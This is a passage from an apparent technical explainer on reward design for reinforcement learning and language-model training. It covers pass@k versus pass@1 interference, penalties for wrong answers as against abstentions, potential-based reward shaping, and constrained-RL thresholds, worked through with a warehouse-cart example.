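They also checked whether the benefit could come from rewarding some wrong answers. Reversing the reward on 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers made the model worse on both pass@1 and pass@k, and the higher the percentage, the worse it did.

### Why training on pass@k can reduce accuracy

Improving pass@k can lower pass@1, and vice versa, even though the two rise together on any single prompt. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain that all prompts share the same parameters, so a change that helps the model with one prompt can hurt it on another. They call this negative *prompt interference*.

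Suppose a model solves one prompt 80% of the time and another 10% of the time, and a small update would lower the first success rate by 2 points and raise the second by 1. Average accuracy would fall by half a point, so training for pass@1 would not make the update. Pass@4 changes by about 0.03 times the change in success rate on the first prompt and 2.9 times the change on the second. Training for pass@4 would therefore make the update, which raises average pass@4 by about 1.4 points.

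Barakat and colleagues express the general condition with an *agreement score* $a(x)$ for each prompt $x$. This is the inner product of that prompt's pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient, and is negative if improving the prompt tends to reduce average accuracy. Writing $J_k$ for average pass@k and $w_k(x)$ for the weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, they show that

$$\langle \nabla J_k, \nabla J_1\rangle = \mathbb{E}_x\big[w_k(x)\,a(x)\big]$$

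If the right-hand side is negative, a small enough step that improves pass@k will reduce pass@1. This requires some prompts to have negative agreement scores, and enough of those prompts to be hard that the weights emphasise them. If improving accuracy on each prompt also improves average accuracy, there is no conflict at any $k$.

In the paper's toy example, two prompts look almost identical to the policy but have opposite correct answers. The policy gets one right about 86% of the time and the other about 10%. One training step on pass@10 raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers average accuracy from 0.48 to 0.46.

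They then looked for the same pattern in two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Hard maths problems had mostly negative agreement scores and easy ones positive scores, and the pass@k weights turned the overall agreement from positive to negative. But they kept only very easy and very hard problems for this test, which makes a conflict more likely. They also measured gradients in just one layer of each network.

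Full training runs provide better evidence. Barakat and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model for pass@8 in five runs and tested it on 500 problems outside its training data. Over 500 steps, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points, from 83.8% to 85.45%, while pass@1 fell by 2.40 points, from 70.07% to 67.67%. The cosine similarity between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when they conflict, fell from 0.03 to −0.25 during training.

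This loss is more worrying than the one in Walder and Karkhanis's table because Barakat and colleagues found that accuracy fell below its level before training. Walder and Karkhanis compared models trained for pass@8 with models trained for pass@1. Chen and colleagues say that pass@k training does not harm pass@1, but their results include drops of 0.7 points for two larger models, again relative to pass@1 training. It is unclear how often a serious loss occurs, because the full run covered only one small model, one benchmark and one value of $k$. A team can track pass@1 separately on easy and hard problems during training, and reduce $k$ if pass@1 falls on the easy ones.

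### Scoring wrong answers and "I don't know"

A different mismatch arises when a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common evaluations encourage models to state falsehoods confidently. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is never worse than declining to answer. Students have the same incentive in exams that don't deduct points for wrong answers.

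Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it gets 68 right and 32 wrong on average. If it admits ignorance, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Guessing raises its accuracy by 8 points, though most users would probably prefer a model that admits ignorance.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each wrong answer, while still giving 0 for an abstention. Answering is then worth $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set that fraction equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

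$$\lambda=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 at $t=0.5$, 3 at $t=0.75$ and 9 at $t=0.9$. With a penalty of 3, the guesser in the example scores 68 − 96 = −28 and the cautious model scores 60. Any penalty above 0.25 would put the cautious model first, because a penalty of 0.25 corresponds to a threshold of 20%, which is the chance that any given guess is right.

The right confidence threshold depends on how bad a mistake is. When the warehouse cart reads a damaged label, for example, it can either deliver the box or call a worker. If, compared with calling, a correct delivery saves the worker one minute and a wrong one adds three, the cart should deliver only when it is more than 75% sure. Unlike the limit of 25 contacts, which applies to a measured cost, this threshold applies to the cart's confidence.

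### Training at one threshold and scoring at another

Suppose a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions and is always accurate, so that it gets 70% of the answers right when it is 70% confident. Training with threshold $s$ teaches it to answer only when its confidence is above $s$. If the evaluation uses threshold $t$, the average score per question is

$$\int_s^1 \frac{p-t}{1-t}\,dp = \frac{1-t}{2}-\frac{(t-s)^2}{2(1-t)}$$

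The last term is the cost of the mismatch. It grows with the square of the gap between the thresholds, so a small gap does little harm. The same gap costs more when the evaluation is stricter. For 100 questions, the expected scores are:

| Trained at | Wrong answers | Scored at 0 | Scored at 0.5 | Scored at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answers) | 50 | 50 | 0 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 0 |
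| 0.75 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 18.8 | 12.5 |

A model trained on accuracy alone scores very badly on a test that deducts 3 points for each mistake. A model trained at 0.75 gets less than half the available score on a test that doesn't penalize mistakes, because it leaves three-quarters of the questions unanswered.

Real models are not so well calibrated. A model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time will answer at a threshold of 0.75. Its confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points, but it loses 0.2 on average. A high penalty can also stop learning if a team introduces it too early. If a model is right only 30% of the time and its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, it loses 1.8 points on average by answering at that threshold. It may learn to say "I don't know" to everything, which leaves no correct answers to reinforce.

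Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of this kind in *TruthRL*. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. They report fewer hallucinations than with a reward that only separates right from wrong.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead had the model state its confidence with each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore earns −0.81, and a correct one earns 0.99. Whatever its chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating that chance as its confidence. Training improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Developers also don't need to choose a confidence threshold during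 training, because users can discard answers below 50% confidence in one setting and below 90% in another.

### When to change the evaluation instead

Copying the scoring rule into the reward is a mistake if the scoring rule is bad. Matching the reward to an accuracy-only test will train the model to guess, while rewarding abstention will produce a more useful model that falls in the rankings, as the cautious model did by 8 points. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks treat uncertainty, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in the other benchmarks. They also propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that the penalty is specified before the model answers or abstains.

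Penalties of 1 and 9 for a wrong answer can rank the same models differently, so any single choice may seem arbitrary. This also applies to accuracy-only tests, which set the penalty to zero. A benchmark could avoid choosing a penalty by publishing the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that a hospital and a quiz app could each apply their own.

Pass@k is a sensible score for a coding tool that runs unit tests on eight programs and submits one that passes. It doesn't suit a chatbot that shows people one answer, because a correct answer among seven they never see doesn't help them. Barakat and colleagues list several reasons why pass@1 often still matters, including limits on time and cost and the lack of a reliable check for every prompt. A team facing these constraints should evaluate pass@1, even if it trains partly on pass@k.

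The best of four is a fair score for the cart's planner if the planner generates four routes and tests them in an accurate simulator, and the cart then drives the best one. If the cart drives the first route the planner generates, the best of four is not a fair score, because the cart can hit a shelf even when the other three routes would have been better.

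## Adding shaping terms without changing the best policy

A reward that differs from the final score can still help a model learn. For example, training for pass@8 improved the results of later training for pass@1. Shaping terms also help by rewarding intermediate progress, and a short proof shows that one kind of shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged.

### How a progress bonus goes wrong

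Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled near the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. The program earned reward on the part of each circle that brought the bicycle closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

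The warehouse cart can fail in the same way. Suppose a training episode ends with one delivery, worth 1 point, and the discount rate is 0.99. The cart starts at A, 30 metres from the loading bay, and can drive straight there in three steps, passing B at 20 metres and C at 10 metres. From C it can also turn away to D, at 20 metres, and return to A, completing a four-step lap. To encourage progress, the designers add 0.1 points for each step that brings the cart 10 metres closer to the bay.

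A lap now earns two bonuses. Driving straight to the bay is worth 1.28 points in total, while circling forever is worth 5.05, so the best policy never delivers anything.

### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designers choose a *potential* $\Phi$, a function that gives each state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. The shaping term for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

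$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns points, and moving back costs them. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials in the sum cancel because each appears twice with opposite signs. For example, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true if the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, because $\gamma^T$ approaches zero. The policy doesn't control the starting state, so it can't change this amount.

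For the cart, let the potential be minus the distance to the bay divided by 100. That gives −0.3 at A, −0.2 at B and D, −0.1 at C and 0 at the bay. The table compares the discounted returns.

| Route from A | No shaping | One-way bonus | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the bay | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| One lap, then to the bay | 0.94 | 1.43 | 1.24 |
| Laps forever | 0 | 5.05 | 0.30 |

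The potential-based term adds 0.30 to every route, so it doesn't change the differences between them. A single lap still gains about 0.012 points, but an endless series of laps adds up to only 0.30, which the direct route collects in three steps. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward at all. The correct claim is that looping can't raise the total.

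Leaving out the factor $\gamma$ in the formula can change the best policy. Suppose the cart is waiting beside the bay at a potential of 10, and finishing the delivery takes it to a potential of 0. Without $\gamma$, finishing loses 10 points of shaping reward and earns 1 point for the delivery, while waiting loses nothing, so the best policy is to wait forever. With $\gamma$, waiting loses 0.1 points per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 10 over time, so delivering is better by 1 point, just as it is without shaping.

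A lemma in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that potential-based shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just the best policy. Klassen adds that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original one, which is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

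Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may make a worse policy look best unless the designers know more about the task. For example, designers who know the map, the discount rate and the value of a delivery can work out that a one-way bonus below about 0.02 on the cart's loop would leave the direct route ahead of endless laps. They can't work out that limit without all three, and another warehouse might have a more profitable loop.

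### Choosing the potential

The ideal potential is the *optimal value function*, which gives the highest expected return obtainable from each state. With that potential, the best action in every state earns a shaped reward of zero on average and every worse action earns less, so the reward reflects a mistake immediately. On the map, the cart would lose about 0.04 points as soon as it turned away at C. Nobody knows the optimal values before training, but a rough estimate can serve as the potential.

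Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made such an estimate for a grid world, a simple test problem in which a program moves between squares and loses a point per step. Each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated that a move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tested half that potential. In a harder version, where the program had to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, they based the potential on how many of the five stages remained.

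Many algorithms keep *Q-values*, estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential. So the potential works like an initial guess, which experience later corrects.

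This makes it fairly safe to get the guess from an unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to learn a potential that estimates how close a state is to the goal, and keeps improving it throughout training. Mistakes in the potential should only slow learning, whereas mistakes in a reward written by such a model would change the target. Bahrpeyma considers this a promising design but has not independently verified the paper's claim that it preserves the best policy.

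### Where the guarantee breaks

The potential at the end of an episode has to be zero, or at least the same whatever the policy does. Suppose the designers give the bay a potential of 10 and a shelf next to it 9.9, and that an episode ends with either a delivery or a crash. The safe route takes 40 steps and hitting the shelf takes 10. Without shaping, the delivery is worth 0.68 points and the crash 0. If the final potentials aren't reset to zero, the delivery is worth 7.4 and the crash 9.0, before subtracting the starting potential that both share, so the cart scores higher by crashing. A neural network that learns the potential won't necessarily output zero in final states, so Bahrpeyma advises imposing the condition explicitly.

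Potentials may change during training. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to this case in 2012, provided that each step uses the potential in force when the learner leaves one state and the potential in force when it arrives at the next:

$$F_k(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s)$$

The terms then still cancel, because the learner leaves each state at the same potential with which it arrived.

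Many algorithms, however, store past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. If the code keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but recalculates the potential for the state it reached, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both restores a valid shaping term, but the learner's target then changes whenever the potential does. Storing both original values preserves the rewards as the learner received them, though each batch will mix rewards from different stages of training. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these options. The simplest solution is to keep the potential fixed or use an algorithm that learns only from fresh data.

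Extending the guarantee to arbitrary advice has proved harder. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any extra reward into a changing potential that also depends on the action. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can alter the best policy, and that fixing this flaw removes much of the benefit. Part of the difficulty is that a potential that depends on the action shifts some actions' values more than others. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the learner therefore has to add the potential back before choosing an action. A potential that depends only on the state needs no such correction because it shifts all actions' values equally.

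Even with a perfect implementation, training may not find the best policy. Suppose the direct line from the cart to the bay passes through a row of shelves. A potential based on straight-line distance leads the cart into a dead-end aisle, and the cart loses points at every step on the way out. The route around the shelves is still the best policy, but the cart may not discover it before training ends. Bahrpeyma cites work by Gupta and colleagues identifying settings where potential-based shaping substantially reduces performance. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that learning speed depends on how designers define the potential.

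Wiewiora's proof applies to learners that store a separate value for each state and action, whereas a neural network shares its parameters between states, so a change in one estimate affects others. In theory, adding a constant to the potential in a never-ending task does not change the ranking of policies, but Müller and Kudenko found that it measurably affected learning with neural networks. A team may therefore have to tune the potential's offset and scale like any other training setting.

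### Shaping can't repair a bad reward

Because potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, it also preserves any mistakes in that ranking. With a contact penalty of 0.2, the fast policy scored highest under the cart's reward, but it fails the evaluation. Adding 0.3 to every policy's score leaves the fast policy ranked first, so good shaping would only help the cart learn that policy sooner.

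The same applies if a team adds potential-based shaping to the reward model's score when training a language model. The guarantee then covers the policy that the reward model scores highest, even if the model scores long answers higher. The proof does not address whether the reward model still reflects what people want as the policy changes, which Bahrpeyma stresses is the main safety question for systems trained on human preferences.

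A related technique for language models spreads the score for a whole answer over its *tokens*, the word fragments the model produces one at a time. Training can then identify sooner which parts of an answer helped. If the token rewards add up to the original score and there is no discounting, each answer's total reward stays the same, so any mistake in the original score remains.

### Why a penalty is different

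A penalty for hard contacts, unlike a term that preserves the ranking of policies, is meant to change which policy is best. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 1 moved the steady policy ahead of the fast one, as the operators wanted.

Suppose we turn the penalty into potential-based shaping by setting the potential to minus the number of contacts so far in the shift, with no discounting. The cart then loses a point each time it hits something. The potential has to return to zero at the end of the shift, so a cart with 41 contacts gets all 41 points back. The shaping term gives the cart prompt feedback about each contact but no reason to avoid any.

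Most penalties, such as those for using energy, jerky steering or long answers, are not offset in this way. They are part of the target, whatever the code calls them, so designers need to ask whether the best policy under these penalties is the one they want. The size of a penalty and the point where it begins should depend on the limit it is meant to enforce.

*Exploration bonuses* can have the same effect. They reward a learner for visiting unfamiliar states, because otherwise it might never come across the task's reward. These bonuses usually shrink as states become familiar, but they are not potential-based, and a learner may keep looking for novelty instead of finishing the task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) corrects them using the learner's estimates of how much task reward and bonus it can still collect. According to Bahrpeyma, the correction kept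 the benefit of exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, where earlier corrections did no better than no bonus. The guarantee that the correction preserves the best policy assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

### Fading shaping out

A team can also reduce a shaping term's weight to zero before training ends. This works with any kind of term, because at zero weight the learner trains on the original reward alone. But by then the policy may have learned behavior that further training can't easily change.

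Suppose the cart's designers reduce the one-way bonus steadily from 0.1 to zero. For roughly the first 80% of the fade, until the bonus falls below about 0.02, circling earns more reward than driving straight to the bay. By then the cart may almost never reach the bay, so it rarely receives the delivery reward that would correct it. The designers need to leave enough training time after the fade, with enough random variation in the cart's actions for it to rediscover deliveries.

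A potential-based term doesn't have to fade to protect the target, but a team may still want to remove it if the potential is crude. If the weight changes only between episodes, the terms within each episode cancel as usual. If it changes during an episode, they may not. For example, with no discounting, a cart that approaches the bay at full weight and drives away at half weight earns 0.2 and pays back only 0.1. The weight has to go inside the potential, as Bahrpeyma points out:

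$$F_k=\gamma w_{k+1}\Phi(s')-w_k\Phi(s)$$

Behboudian and colleagues' method, *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, leaves the reward unchanged. It applies advice directly to the choice of action and gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero. Under the method's conditions, the learner reaches an optimal policy even if the advice is bad, and good advice can still speed up learning.

Robotics teams have tried less rigid schedules. In Reward Training Wheels, a teacher program adjusts the weights of extra rewards as the learner improves. Bahrpeyma reports that it outperformed manually designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle. Because it adjusts the weights based on measured performance, it can drop a term that has stopped helping, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. None of the published methods that the review classifies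 both chooses its shaping terms by measured performance and has an exact guarantee of preserving the best policy. The review is not exhaustive, and the theory doesn't rule out such a method.

The potential-based form is usually the better starting point for a progress bonus, because it leaves the best policy unchanged from the first episode and needs no fading schedule. Fading is more useful for guidance that designers can't easily express as a potential, such as a bonus for imitating a human driver.

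### Checking that shaping has stayed separate

The training code should log each part of the reward separately, before any step that rescales or combines the parts. For the cart, it should log delivery points, contact penalties and each shaping term separately. Automatically rescaling the combined reward can change the balance between these parts during training, and a single reward curve would hide this change.

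The telescoping sum also helps find errors in the code. Every completed episode that starts at A should have a discounted shaping total of 0.30, whatever the cart did. If some episodes total 0.45, the code may have left out $\gamma$ or given the final state a nonzero potential. Episodes that the simulator cut off early need a separate check because their last potential has not yet returned to zero. A one-way bonus has no fixed total, but if its total keeps rising while the number of deliveries does not, that suggests the cart has found a loop.

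The operators should judge progress by the *unshaped return*, which leaves out every shaping term but keeps the penalties because they are part of the target. Bahrpeyma recommends tracking it throughout training and reporting the shaped return separately. The circling cart from the first example would have a shaped return of 5.05 points, against 1.28, but an unshaped return of zero.

The most direct check is to continue training the finished policy with shaping off. A second copy should get the same amount of extra training with shaping on, because the policy might improve just from more training. If only the copy without shaping improves, the shaping was probably holding the policy back. Potential-based shaping lowers every value estimate by $\Phi(s)$, so an algorithm that keeps these estimates should add $\Phi(s)$ back when shaping is turned off. Otherwise, the learner will respond to the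 change in reward as if the task had changed.

Training a new policy from scratch without shaping tests whether the task needed shaping at all, which even experts don't always check. If the new policy never completes a delivery, that is little evidence about whether shaping changed the target, because rare rewards may have been the reason for adding shaping.

Bahrpeyma also suggests testing with deliberately misleading guidance. The operators could use a potential that rises as the cart moves away from the bay. Given enough training, a correct implementation should still produce a cart that delivers. If the cart doesn't deliver and the logged totals are correct, the operators have learned that a bad potential can keep it from learning to deliver within their training budget, even though the best policy hasn't changed.

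## Setting the thresholds in penalties and constraints

A poorly chosen shaping potential mostly slows learning, but a poorly chosen penalty or limit changes which policy is optimal in training. The cart's operators have decided to train on the contact sensor, and their evaluation rejects any policy that averages more than 25 hard contacts over 100 shifts. If they also used 25 as the training limit, a policy whose true average was exactly 25 would fail about half the time, because its measured average would vary around 25. With a strict pass mark, the training threshold should usually be lower than the evaluation threshold. The operators can estimate how large this gap, the *margin*, needs to be.

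### A fixed price or a fixed level

A fixed penalty determines how many extra deliveries justify an extra contact. If a delivery earns 1 point and a contact loses 1, the best policy accepts an extra contact whenever it brings more than one extra delivery, regardless of the threshold of 25.

The slow, steady and fast policies from the first section show how loosely the penalty controls the number of contacts. Going from slow to steady adds 12 deliveries and 6 contacts, or 2 deliveries per contact. Going from steady to fast adds 8 deliveries and 17 contacts, or 0.47 per contact. Any penalty between 0.47 and 2 therefore selects the steady policy with its 24 contacts, while a penalty of 0.45 selects the fast one with 41. The operators would have to find this range by trial and error, and it moves whenever they change the rest of the reward. If they doubled the value of a delivery, a penalty of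 0.9 would select the fast policy instead of the steady one.

A *constrained problem* fixes the level instead. Writing $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, the aim is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d$$

For the cart, the cost is the number of contacts in a shift, and $d$ is 25. Researchers call a task with such a limit a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A limit on expected total cost is the most common kind in the field, according to Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. They prefer explicit limits partly because, with a penalty in the reward, the designer has to balance safety against performance by hand.

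A fixed penalty is still the better choice when the harm has a price. If every contact costs about the same in repairs, whether it is the tenth of the shift or the fortieth, the operators can subtract that cost from the reward without setting a limit on the number of contacts.

### How a multiplier finds the price

Many algorithms enforce a limit by turning it into a penalty and adjusting the penalty's size during training. They work with the *Lagrangian*:

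$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$, which can't be negative, is the current price of a unit of cost. For a given $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the policy trains exactly as it would with a fixed penalty of $\lambda$. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost, $\hat C$.
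2. Update the policy to increase $J(\pi)-\lambda C(\pi)$.
3. Update the price with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat C-d)\big)$$

The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

This example uses a step size of 0.02 and a price that starts at zero, and assumes that training always finds the best of the cart's three policies at the current price. The fast policy is best at first. It is 16 contacts over the limit, so the price rises to 0.32, which is still too low to change the best policy, and then to 0.64. Now the steady policy is best. It is 1 contact under the limit, so the price falls by 0.02 per round until it reaches 0.46, when the fast policy becomes best again and the price rises to 0.78. The cycle then repeats every 17 rounds, with the fast policy in one round and the steady policy in the other 16.

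The average over a cycle is exactly 25 contacts, though none of the policies makes 25. An operator who stopped training at a random moment would have a 1 in 17 chance of saving the fast policy. Neural networks change more gradually, but oscillation is a known problem. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, found that the standard method oscillated in their experiments. They damp the oscillation by rewarding some randomness in the policy and pulling the multiplier slightly towards zero at each update. When they removed this damping, severe oscillations returned.

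Other methods adjust the penalty weight differently, for example by raising it while the policy exceeds the limit. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven methods, including a fixed penalty and a learned multiplier, on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. None did best on every task.

### Why policies gather just under a limit

Contacts below the limit aren't penalized, so the best policy usually makes about as many as the limit allows, as explained in the section on choosing metrics. Successful training runs might all score between 24 and 25, and with a standard error of 1 the differences are mostly noise. The operators can't tell from these scores which policy could have managed 15 contacts with only a few deliveries lost. Policies this close to the limit also tend to exceed it at the same time. If a busier season adds 5% to every policy's contacts, a policy that averaged 24.5 will average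 25.7, which is above the limit.

The multiplier provides some of the lost information. With the limit at 25, it hovers around 0.47, which means that one more permitted contact would be worth about half a delivery. With the limit at 23, it settles around 2, so one more contact would be worth about two deliveries. The contact counts would look unremarkable in both cases and wouldn't reveal this difference.

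### Four ways to use the limit

The operators could train with the evaluation limit, a tighter limit, a penalty that grows as the cart approaches the limit, or a penalty with no threshold. To compare these options, assume that the cart can also learn policies on the straight lines between the three known ones. Contacts per shift still have a standard deviation of 10.

| Training rule | Average contacts | Deliveries per shift | Chance of passing |
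|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 25 | 25 | 72.5 | 50% |
| Limit of 23 | 23 | 70 | 98% |
| Penalty that grows from 20 contacts | 22 | 68 | 99.9% |
| 1 point per contact, no threshold | 24 | 72 | 84% |

The first rule is reasonable if the evaluation has little noise or narrowly missing the threshold does little harm. The last rule did fairly well here, but only because 1 point happens to be in the right range. Unlike a limit, it keeps rewarding improvement below 25, so if a better sensor made contacts easy to avoid, training would keep reducing them.

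The growing penalty is a *ramp*. In the table, the added penalty for one more contact is zero at an average of 20 and rises by 1 point with each contact after that. The cart stops adding contacts at 22, where the added penalty equals the 2 points it would earn from the 2 extra deliveries. A ramp therefore gives the operators some control over the contact level without a multiplier, but that level still depends on how many points a contact brings in. If each delivery earned twice as many points, the cart would stop at 24.

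A ramp also gives the learner better information than a flat penalty for exceeding 25 contacts. Under a flat penalty, a policy that improves from 41 contacts to 30 is penalized the same amount, so training gets little signal for reducing contacts. A penalty proportional to the excess avoids this problem but still applies only once the cart is over the limit.

The operators also have to apply the ramp or limit to the average over many shifts. The steady policy exceeds 25 contacts in about 46% of shifts, so code that penalizes each shift's contacts above 25 would penalize this policy even though its average meets the limit.

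### A ramp for long answers

Developers of language models face the same choice when they cap the number of tokens in an answer. An answer that reaches the cap stops before its conclusion. If training treats that answer as wrong, it penalizes the model for reasoning that may have been sound.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, an open system for training language models on maths problems, used a ramp before the cap. For an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, they add this term to the reward:

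$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[8pt] -1 & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

They set $L_{\max}$ to 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$, the length of the ramp, to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway along the ramp, scores 0.5. A correct answer of 20,480 tokens scores 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

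On the ramp, 410 extra tokens reduce the reward by about 0.1 points. A correct answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one, so the extra tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of being right by at least 5 percentage points. Before the ramp, extra tokens carry no penalty. The penalty therefore keeps answers away from the cap without making the model brief overall, and a model that benefits from thinking longer may end up giving many answers of around 16,000 tokens. A penalty on every token would shorten all answers, including those to hard problems that need the length.

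The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, averaging over 32 attempts. They added their changes to ordinary GRPO one after another. Leaving cut-off answers out of the training update raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Changing the limits on each policy update brought it to 38%, the ramp to 41%, and the remaining changes to 50%. The ramp added 3 points, though it might have added more or less if the changes had been made in a different order. The earlier gain of 6 points suggests that penalizing cut-off answers as if they were wrong had substantially reduced accuracy.

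The ramp's effect on training also depends on how much the scores in a group vary, because GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are correct, their scores differ only by the length penalty, and the division turns even a tiny penalty into a full-sized training signal. The complete DAPO system avoids this case because it discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong.

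### Calculating the margin

For a limit on an average over $n$ shifts with standard deviation $\sigma$, the training threshold should be

$$d_{\text{train}}=d-z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $z$ sets the chance of passing. A $z$ of 1 gives 84%, 1.64 gives 95% and 2 gives 98%. The cart's standard error is 1, so a training threshold of 23 corresponds to a $z$ of 2.

A longer evaluation can replace part of the margin. Over 400 shifts, the standard error would be 0.5, so the operators could train at 24 with the same 98% chance of passing. Based on the table, the extra 300 shifts of testing would allow 2 more deliveries in every later shift.

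The formula assumes that training hits its target exactly. If finished policies scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 1.5 contacts, the combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{1^2+1.5^2}$, or about 1.8. The same confidence then requires a target of about 21.4.

It also assumes that a policy behaves the same way in training and evaluation. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated industrial problems such as managing stock and scheduling power plants. They set a cost budget of 25 and compared costs at the end of training with the average over 10 evaluation episodes. They counted a gap as significant if it was more than both 100 and 30%. In six of the eight problems they report on, at least one algorithm had a significant gap in cost.

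A gap of 100 is four times the budget, so a margin of a few units would make no difference. Statistical noise can't explain most of these gaps, because seven of the eight problems contain no randomness. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest several causes, including penalties that adapt too slowly and learning from data that no longer matches the current policy. Many algorithms also failed to meet the budget. The most reliable one, which combines a multiplier with limits on how far each update can change the policy, met it in five of the eight problems.

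The cart's operators should therefore measure the gap on a trial policy before they choose a margin. If evaluation shifts produce 3 more contacts on average than training shifts, the target falls from 23 to 20, and deliveries fall to 64. With deliveries that low, it would make more sense to find out why the simulator is too easy than to accept the lower target.

Sometimes the limit itself is uncertain. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider a vehicle that drives on unfamiliar roads and has to estimate the safety threshold from experience. Their algorithm can use either the strict or the lenient end of the range of plausible thresholds. If the operators of a new warehouse believed the acceptable number of contacts was between 22 and 28, the strict version would train with a limit of 22 and the lenient one with a limit of 28. As more data comes in, the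 range narrows and the strict version becomes less cautious. Zuo and He find the usual trade-off, in which stricter thresholds reduce violations but can lower reward.

### Limits on single shifts

A limit on each shift is much stricter than a limit on the average. If 95% of individual shifts must stay under 25 contacts, averaging no longer reduces the noise. The target becomes 25 − 1.64 × 10, or about 8.6, which none of the three policies comes close to meeting.

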